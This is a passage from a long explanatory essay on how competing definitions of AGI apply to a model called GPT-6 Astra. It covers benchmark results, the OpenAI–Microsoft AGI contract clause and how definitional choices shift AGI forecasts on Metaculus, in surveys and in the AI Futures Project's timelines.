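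Chollet's definition also allows a system to pass and still have a jagged profile. It concerns the speed of learning, and a fast learner can be bad at anything it hasn't practised, just as a bright 17-year-old who has never tried plumbing is usually bad at it. A gap counts against the system only if it remains after as much practice as a person would need. If Astra's gaps closed that quickly, its profile would only reflect what OpenAI had trained it on so far. If they didn't, that wouldn't refute the definition, but it would show that 135 grid games are a poor sample of "any skill a human can" acquire.

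Nobody can tell which from a list of scores, because the list doesn't show how much practice lies behind each one. Learning a game is also different from keeping what one has learned, as an apprentice plumber does when building on last year's work. Astra learns within a run, and in OpenAI's coding software it can keep notes during a long session and search earlier parts of it. But no ARC-AGI-3 game lasts long enough to test whether a model can build up skill over years.

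### Astra's profile outside mathematics

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results on several dozen tests. The right-hand column of this selection shows the highest score by any other model in OpenAI's table.

| Kind of work | Test | Astra | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 95.3% |
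| Using a computer | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Long tasks as an agent | Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Expert knowledge in many subjects | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Automating business tasks | AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Data science | OpenAI's internal tasks | 40.9% | 34.7% |

OpenAI itself ran the evaluations of Astra. Outsiders designed most of the tests, but OpenAI created the data science tasks and others on design, database migration and medicinal chemistry, so nobody outside the company can check them. Each figure is Astra's best score at any reasoning setting, so a customer using a single setting might get lower scores on some tests.

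Percentages on different tests don't share a scale, so the gap between 97.6% and 40.9% doesn't show that Astra's abilities are uneven. A score of 41% could be far above or far below what an office worker would manage, and the table has no human results to compare it with. The index that Morris and colleagues proposed needs a human average and spread for each test, but OpenAI's figures allow a comparison only with other models. Astra is almost ten points ahead of its nearest rival in mathematics and nearly eight behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam. It also scores 61.2 to Fable 5.1's 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, so if Astra's general level makes it an AGI, Fable 5.1 is one too.

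These figures don't show that Astra meets Brockman's earlier definition either. A minimum level of ability on "almost any" computer task should be reflected in the results for computer use and automation, but Astra scores below 75% in one and below 50% in the other.

Later OpenAI models became known for mathematics too. AGI Society notes that the company's Navier-Stokes result came from an internal model more capable than Astra, while Astra formalized and verified the proof. The 722 manuscripts of October also came from an unreleased model. Neither achievement counts towards Astra's profile, and in later models' profiles they raise only the score in the top row, where Astra was already near the maximum. Only new scores on the same tests, under the same conditions, could show whether later models have improved in the lower rows.

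### Other tests and other objections

The AGI Society, which supports AGI research, compared the evidence on Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It found no generally accepted test. The only evidence on the Turing test and the Lovelace Test came from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Some of the proposed tests require a body, such as Steve Wozniak's, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Astra's results cover several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but nobody had tested it directly on the others.

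Gary Marcus, who helped write the ten-ability definition, accused Huang of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He was more respectful of Astra itself. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was pleased that the model wrote down compact symbolic descriptions of each game, since he had argued for years that AI needs such models of the world. He doubted that the ability was robust, and expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world.

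Marcus wanted to see GPT-6 Astra attempt a different test. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet at 10:1 odds on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They chose ten tasks and regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering a new video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Others require Pulitzer-quality books and Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no human involvement. Superhuman mathematics could count towards at most two of the ten tasks.

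On launch day Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks in the bet. The case that AI has succeeded at two of them has since become stronger. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median player, although commercial video games are far more complicated. AI systems also formalised research mathematics on a very large scale that autumn, but the bet requires them to handle any proof in the literature.

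Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that Marcus had a definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The objection to their difficulty is fair, because most adults are generally intelligent, yet hardly any could write a Pulitzer-quality book, let alone pass eight of the ten tasks. But the bet that set those tasks is older than the ten-ability definition, so Marcus didn't invent it to exclude Astra.

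Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also thinks ARC-AGI-3 tests one part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe that Astra is an AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But that premise only supports the conclusion that nobody can say whether Astra is an AGI.

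Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, doubts that AGI has arrived. He told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does things he could do himself, though it does them faster. But a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do, faster, would meet most definitions of AGI, so the strength of his objection depends largely on how varied the tasks he gave it were.

### The case that general intelligence is already here

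Walsh is right only if a trivial failure counts against general intelligence. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks denied that it does in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. They argue that current AI already has general intelligence, and that critics have been holding it to standards no human meets. In their view, a generally intelligent system can make mistakes, even silly ones, as everybody does. It also doesn't need to be able to do everything, just as a physicist can be generally intelligent without speaking Mandarin or knowing how to change a tyre.

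This is the best argument that a system with uneven abilities can be an AGI, because it treats unevenness as normal. It defeats objections based on a single embarrassing example, such as chatbots that recommended walking to the repair shop. It also rules out judging a system by its weakest field, a standard no person would meet.

People who agree that AGI needn't be perfect or universal can still disagree about how many things it must do and how well it must do them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sets a high standard on both. According to Bauschard, he wants the full range of human cognitive abilities and reasonable consistency across them, so by his standard a system that is brilliant in one area and helpless in another would not qualify.

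The comparison with human gaps is also incomplete. People forgive the physicist who can't change a tyre because she could learn in an afternoon and has just chosen to practise other things. A model's gap is comparable if the model could close it as easily. That returns to Chollet's question about learning, which the *Nature* comment can't answer by pointing to what models already do.

Marcus replied in *Nature* with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. The longer version of their response, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world, and says that flexibility has historically been central to what AGI means. Gubrud's 1997 definition, which was based on usability, supports that. ARC-AGI-3 has weakened the objection a little, because its games reward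 adapting to something new and are hard to prepare for, but both sides can cite it because it is still a benchmark.

### One claim under six kinds of definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, uses rival groups of AGI definitions to assess the claim that current AI is AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim is his reconstruction of a common argument, not a quotation. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so it does not cover Astra.

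| What the definition counts | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | "better than people at most tasks" | AGI, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic value | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers |
| Position on a scale | DeepMind's Levels of AGI | "Emerging", below the level most people mean by AGI |
| A human ability profile | the ten-ability test | Not established |
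| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Chollet | Not established |
| Nothing, since AGI has no single meaning | critics of the term | No verdict |

Only the performance definition can support the claim that AGI has arrived, and whether it does depends on the choice of tasks, which the person making the claim controls. Aguilera Briones also graded an example from each of the first five groups on how well it could settle a public dispute. The performance definition scored worst, and the ability profile and Chollet's definition tied for best, with the same marks on all five criteria.

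He acknowledges that the grades are weak evidence. He chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and the claim, and did the scoring himself, and no one else has tried to reproduce his results. The disagreement remained when he grouped the definitions differently, but he designed that grouping too. He also says that he would benefit professionally if institutions adopted his framework.

The evidence in at least one row is already out of date. The case that AGI has not arrived under Chollet's definition rested on ARC-AGI-2, where the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private problems. OpenAI reports 95% for Astra on that test, though on a different set of problems and with far more computing power than the competition allowed. The verdict can no longer rest on low puzzle scores, and now depends on ARC Prize's own position that high scores don't prove AGI has arrived.

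## OpenAI's definition by economic value and its contract with Microsoft

Aguilera Briones compared definitions of AGI but could not reach a conclusion under the one based on economic value, because test scores don't show whether AI can replace workers. That definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For years, the definition also helped determine what Microsoft would get for its billions of dollars of investment in OpenAI.

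### What the definition requires

An autonomous system can do a job without a person directing every action, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains. OpenAI doesn't specify how much help a "highly" autonomous system may have. Claude was not highly autonomous in its work on the Riemann hypothesis, since Alpöge chose the problem and the approach. Astra takes about 40 minutes per computer task in OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still fails more than a quarter of the tasks. Unless the failures are obvious, a person has to check every task to find them.

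"Most" in OpenAI's definition could refer to jobs, hours, tasks or pay. Suppose an economy has 60 care workers who earn $30,000 a year, 30 office workers who earn $60,000 and 10 specialists who earn $150,000. An AI that outperforms the office workers and specialists covers 40% of the jobs but about 65% of the pay, so it is an AGI if "most" is measured by pay but not if it is measured by jobs.

The charter also doesn't specify which humans the AI must outperform, or how to test whether it does. The Daily Star column *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone can measure this without using the AI in real jobs, or when legal or ethical concerns slow its use. An AI could be better than most doctors in a country that doesn't let it practise medicine. Conversely, a company might replace staff with an AI that does the job worse but costs less.

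"Economically valuable" normally means that someone pays for the work, which excludes raising one's own children but includes looking after someone else's. The mix of paid work also changes over time. In 1800 roughly three-quarters of American workers farmed, so autonomous machines that could only farm might have met OpenAI's definition. The definition requires breadth today only because people earn their living in many different ways.

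### How much paid work is mathematics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a little over 2,000 jobs for mathematicians out of about 155 million jobs in total. Most research mathematicians work at universities, and the bureau groups them with all other college mathematics teachers, many of whom do no research.

| Work | US jobs | Share of jobs | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | about 2,000 | 0.001% | 0.003% |
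| Mathematicians and college mathematics teachers | about 50,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| All computer and mathematical occupations | about 5 million | 3% | 6% |
| All jobs that people can do entirely from home | over 50 million | 37% | 46% |

The figures are rounded, and the pay shares in the upper rows are rough estimates. The bottom row comes from the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, who in 2020 used government descriptions of occupations to work out which jobs people could do from home.

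An AI that surpassed every mathematician but could do nothing else would cover work that accounts for at most about 0.05% of American pay. Adding all programming and other computer occupations would raise the share to about 6%. Even an AI that outperformed people at every job they can do from home would fall just short of half, although it might exceed half if tasks were counted instead of jobs, because nurses and mechanics also do paperwork. Whether a superhuman mathematician meets OpenAI's definition therefore depends almost entirely on how well it does other work.

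### The value of mathematics beyond mathematicians' pay

Counting mathematicians' jobs and pay leaves out most of the value of mathematics to other people. Number theory had few practical uses until the 1970s, when cryptographers based encryption on it that later protected online payments. An AI that discovers better algorithms could likewise affect far more of the economy than the jobs of the mathematicians it outperforms.

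The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value their innovations created. If the same is true of mathematicians, their work is worth about 50 times their pay. Multiplying the 0.05% in the table by 50 gives 2.5%, which is far from "most". The multiplier would have to be about 1,000 to reach half.

It is also hard to decide how much of the value to credit to mathematics. Online payments need programmers, chip makers and electricians too. Each group could claim the full value because the system would fail without its work, but together those claims would add up to far more than 100%.

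Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has suggested using 10% annual growth in the world economy as the measure, which would include indirect benefits. But a single narrow invention, such as a very cheap source of energy, might also produce that growth.

The indirect value of mathematics supports calling a mathematical AI a step towards AGI more than it supports calling it an AGI already. An AI might discover an algorithm that transforms shipping and still be unable to run a port. If its discoveries led to another AI that could run one, the second AI's work would count under OpenAI's definition.

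### How much paid work AI can do

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test close to its own definition of AGI. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their work, and other professionals compared the AI's results with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on just under 48% of the tasks. By December, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for its own GPT-5.2. That score meets the definition's threshold of "most" work if "work" means these tasks and a tie counts as outperforming.

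OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch announcement and the safety report for Astra, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. The newsletter acknowledges that the omission doesn't disprove AGI and that a high score wouldn't prove it, because GDPval consists of one-shot tasks, whereas people hold jobs for months or years.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, measures larger pieces of work. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. AI agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent,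 Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were basic, such as unfinished work or files that didn't open.

AI therefore seemed to match experts on almost half of paid tasks in September and to complete one paid project in 40 a month later. The tests cover different kinds of work, but the projects' greater length alone could produce a gap this large. An agent with a 48% chance of doing each task well would have a 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%, chance of doing well on all five tasks in a five-task project. This assumes that the tasks are independent and that the client accepts no weak parts.

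Both results are too old to show what Astra can do. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves dealing with clients or managing a team, so even a perfect score would not show that AI can do most jobs. But the comparison shows that a model can do well on most tasks and still be unable to do most jobs alone.

### What Microsoft stood to lose

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI announced that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces that phrase through the companies' later statements. The companies' contract became public in 2026 as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The contract used the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI almost word for word, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition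 of AGI was just revealed*.

OpenAI later said that the board of its non-profit parent would decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat reports that the board had six members at the time, and quotes OpenAI as saying that an AGI would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Under this wording, Microsoft would have kept its rights to earlier models but lost access to the most valuable one.

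Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). The definition of AGI affected the value of that investment, and OpenAI had a financial reason to decide that it had built an AGI, while Microsoft had one to disagree. An AI that was superhuman only at mathematics should not have qualified under the charter's wording, but there was no agreed way to measure "most", so Microsoft had to rely on the judgement of OpenAI's board.

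### The $100 billion threshold

In an unpublished 2023 agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly set a profit threshold for AGI. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform people at most valuable work, so a profitable but narrow system would presumably not have qualified.

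The threshold protected Microsoft because OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until AI could earn enough to pay the early investors in full. The threshold was also far from being met, since OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

Profit is poor evidence of general intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, but this did not show that it had built an AGI. An AI that proved every open conjecture and published the proofs for free might earn very little. The contract's profit threshold was easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but somebody still had to judge whether a system had the ability to generate profits it had not yet made.

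### The expert panel and the end of the clause

Nolan (2025) reports that OpenAI completed its conversion to a new for-profit structure in October 2025, after winning over regulators and settling Microsoft's concerns. On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The companies did not name the experts or publish the definition the panel would use.

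They also made less depend on the panel's verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including any AGI, until 2032. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end upon verification or in 2030, whichever came first. At the time of these changes, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, so it could profit from AGI as a shareholder even if it lost some of its contractual rights.

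In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. Two months later, they dropped the AGI trigger. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, it will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. GeekWire cites a report that puts this limit at $38 billion. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

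The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from its wording about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. Greg Brockman confirmed this at the Astra launch in September.

OpenAI and Microsoft did not rely on the charter's wording for long once a declaration of AGI could cost one of them money. They added a profit threshold, then gave the decision to experts, and six months later replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates and a limit on payments. These changes suggest, but don't prove, that the definition was too vague to settle a dispute over so much money. OpenAI also gained the right in April to sell its products through any cloud provider, so Microsoft may have wanted secure payments in return.

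Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he agreed to the expert panel. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They plan to "define what that means" when the time comes rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI still has one promise tied to AGI. Its charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details agreed case by case. A rival's AI that was superhuman only at mathematics would not be enough, because mathematics is a small part of paid work. The rival would have to show that its AI was likely to outperform people at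 most other work within two years. The charter doesn't provide for an independent panel to decide whether it had done so.

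## How definitions move the forecast date of AGI

OpenAI's promise to help a rival depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Forecasts made since 2023 put the arrival of something like AGI anywhere from 2027 to 2116. Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will improve, and many are also predicting different events under similar names.

### Two questions on Metaculus

The website Metaculus combines its users' predictions and publishes the median, the date by which the combined forecast gives an event an even chance of happening. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked users to predict when an AI system would pass four tests. The question's introduction (Metaculus, 2023) describes a "stunning diversity of opinion" in surveys of experts, which the question is meant to narrow. The question was previously titled *When will the first Artificial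 General Intelligence system be devised*, so the site now uses "weakly general" for something it once called AGI.

A second question is about the "first general AI system" and sets four harder tests. A copy on the forecasting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires "a single unified software system" to satisfy all the criteria, so a bundle of specialised programs would not qualify.

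| Question | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Score in the top quarter on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Score reached in 2023; outsiders can't check the training limit |
| | Score 90% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense in reading sentences | Reached in 2023 |
| | Pass a typed Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize | Arguably reached in 2025 |
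| | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | No well-known demonstration |
| First general AI system | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges trying to expose the machine | No well-known demonstration |
| | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions | No well-known demonstration |
| | Average 90% on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Average reached by 2024; the minimum is doubtful |
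| | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Very probably reached |

Metaculus has not ruled on the items one by one, so the right-hand column is only a reading of public results.

The mathematics item was among the first to be met. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, in March 2023, when the threshold was about 600. The harder question has no separate mathematics item, only the school and university mathematics among MMLU's subjects. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would not bring a model closer to meeting either set of criteria.

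One remaining requirement is to explore every room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 game, with less than 100 hours of practice. The game rewards the player so rarely that learning programs used to make no progress. Specialised programs have since explored all the rooms, but with far more practice than that. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the median player, so a current model might well pass if somebody set up the test. The question is when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so the answer may depend partly on when someone runs the test.

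The MMLU item has a different flaw, in that some of the exam's official answers are wrong. Researchers who rechecked the exam in 2024 found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, so a model that knew virology perfectly could still score below 75%.

### Requiring all the items or most of them

Suppose a definition has three items, and AI meets them in 2023, 2025 and 2031. AGI arrives in 2031 if the definition requires all three, and in 2025 if it requires any two. If mathematics is the item met in 2023, meeting it three years sooner changes neither date. In general, if AI meets n items at times T₁ ≤ … ≤ Tₙ, a definition that requires any k of them puts AGI at Tₖ.

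Metaculus requires a system to meet all four of its criteria for weakly general AI, so the date depends on the one that remains, playing a video game. If the question had required only three of the four, weakly general AI would arguably have arrived in 2025, when AI passed the Turing test.

Uncertainty pushes the date back further. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has an even chance of passing the two-hour Turing test by 2032, and an even chance of assembling the model car by then. If the two are independent, the chance that AI has done both by 2032 is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so the median date for doing both is later than for either one. If one advance would probably make both possible, the chance is closer to 50%. A long list of requirements can therefore produce a late date even when the forecaster expects each item fairly soon.

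### How the medians moved

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Both February 2025 figures come from Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on the same day, so changing the wording moved the date by almost five years. The March 2026 figure comes from a copy on Longterm Wiki, and the July 2026 figures come from Metaculus's list of AGI questions.

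Between February 2025 and July 2026, AI went from struggling with research-level mathematics to settling the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Over the same period, the median forecast for the harder question moved by less than three months, and the median for the easier one, on weakly general AI, moved ten months later. A median can move later simply because time passes without the event happening, even if forecasters are no more pessimistic. In July 2025, Metaculus users gave a one-in-four chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 28 December 2025, and it didn't. In August 2025, the middle half of their forecast ran from January 2026 to June 2030. Ruling out the months up to July 2026 and leaving the rest of that forecast unchanged would have moved the median to roughly the first half of 2029. The actual median was August 2028, so forecasters had become somewhat more optimistic.

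In February 2025, Metaculus users also expected the first superintelligence about 42 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to their October 2027 forecast for weakly general AI gives the spring of 2031, more than a year *before* their date for the first general AI system, even though a superintelligence should be a general AI system. Medians don't strictly add, and different people may have answered each question, but the most likely reason for the reversal is that the question about the first general AI system includes a robot and the others may not.

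Forecasts that use identical criteria can still give different headline dates. Manifold's copy of the harder question gives 2036, while Metaculus gives 2032. Manifold reports an expected date, which is an average over a range that runs to 2100, so a small chance of a very late arrival makes its date years later. In another Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system meeting the criteria won't deserve the name AGI. Only seven people traded, and the market's creator will decide the answer, so this is weak evidence. The concern is still reasonable, because a system could pass all four tests and be unable to learn a new job.

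### One survey and a gap of 69 years

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about when machines will overtake people. One group forecast the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another forecast "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the median forecasts as 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour.

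An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines are better and cheaper at every task, it is hard to see which occupation could take another 69 years to automate, yet that is the gap between the survey's median forecasts for tasks and occupations. The gap was not peculiar to one survey, since the previous year's medians were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

Katja Grace and her colleagues, who ran the survey, say they don't know the cause but suggest several. It may be a framing effect, in which people think of different things when the same event is described in two ways. The group that forecast full automation had first answered questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon, including one they expected to be among the last automated. This may have made them slower to predict that machines would replace everyone. The researchers told only the other group to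 assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also think that an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as deciding which task to do next.

Whatever the cause, the wording moved the median by more than twice the 24 years between 2023 and 2047. It seems unlikely that many respondents had a firm date in mind for either event.

A newer survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI more exactly, as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts for it in April and May 2026, and their median forecast was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

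Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel's median member thought 80% likely. If the panel is treated as a single forecaster, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. AGI would become more likely than not only after 2050, once the conditional probability passed 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. A headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2050" omits both the demanding definition and the condition that AGI arrives before 2100.

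The definition also requires this performance in "every" occupation, so AI that outperformed nearly all professionals in 99% of those occupations would still not meet it, even if the exceptions were jobs such as stage comedian or hostage negotiator. Superhuman performance in mathematics would meet the standard only for mathematicians and perhaps a few related jobs.

### Forecasts that avoid the word AGI

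Vague terms make predictions harder to check later. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but had to define the term exactly before putting the chance at about 6%.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly asks what an AI company would do. Its main milestones are:

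- An automated coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When the group writes "AGI" in its charts, it means this.

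An automated coder would come close to excelling in a single field only, while a top-expert-dominating AI would be an AGI under nearly any definition that excludes physical work. Forecasters who date the two separately don't have to decide which one counts as AGI.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple way to date the automated coder. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers, and d is the doubling time, then

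months to wait = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, set U at 2, U* at 20 and d at five months. That requires log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which take 21 months and give a date of May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff imply, would bring the date forward to November 2027. With a five-month doubling time but an uplift today of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be spring 2030. Everyone using the formula defines an automated coder the same way, so if their dates differ, they can find out which measurement they disagree about.

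The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* lists his colleague Eli Lifland's median for AGI in the top-expert sense as 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July, and 2035 by November. Lifland used the same milestone each time, so the later dates reflect a change in his expectations about AI.

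Forecasts can be ambiguous even when their milestones are exact. Until August, the forecasters had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some had been assuming no such slowdown. All their forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as the technology permits.

### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Forecasters still changed their AGI dates within days.

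Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given an even chance of one before 2029. His model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by November as much as METR's figures implied. The update also gave a 35–65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project site, Kokotajlo's August figure for that was 23%.

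They used several methods to forecast the same milestone. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending what staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These forecasts differ by at most a little over a year, far less than the gap between the two wordings in the AI Impacts survey. But the methods share authors and much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

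Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying. He also complains that people use "timelines" to mean different things, including the date when AI can do approximately everything better than people, the date when humans drop out of AI research, and the date after which human decisions no longer matter.

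How much the definition of AGI changes the forecast date depends on what happens after AI takes over AI research, which forecasters disagree about. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updates strongly towards the view that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, and moderately towards the view that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. If both views are right, the automated coder, AGI and superintelligence could arrive within a year or two of each other, and the choice of definition would hardly affect the date. If AI automates research but progress doesn't accelerate, they could arrive decades apart.

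### What the mathematics results should have changed

Lifland and colleagues published their revision ten days before Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, so the proof can't have caused it. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts were already a month old and could have influenced the revision, but Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single influence.

A mathematical breakthrough can affect a forecast in two ways. It can meet one of the definition's requirements, which matters only if that requirement would otherwise have been met last. It can also be evidence that AI is improving faster than expected at everything else. For both Metaculus questions, the first effect is zero because AI had long since met the mathematics requirements. The second should be small, since progress in proving theorems is weak evidence of when a robot will be able to build a model car.

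AI's success in mathematics affects the AI Impacts forecast more. In 2023 its respondents thought AI would take until around the middle of the century to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, about as long as it would take to become better than people at every task. They expected mathematics to be one of the last fields in which AI surpassed people, but it happened more than twenty years earlier than they predicted. Anyone who put high-level machine intelligence in the 2040s because of mathematics should now pick an earlier date, though those who were thinking of plumbers or nurses have less reason to.

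Forecasts of automated AI research should also move, since that work is partly mathematics. Understanding AI suggests that the proof resembles the mathematical optimisation used to improve models and might foreshadow faster progress, but adds that nobody knows. The size of the surprise depends on the forecaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, as quoted by thezvi, says that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2035, but he doesn't say which forecasters.

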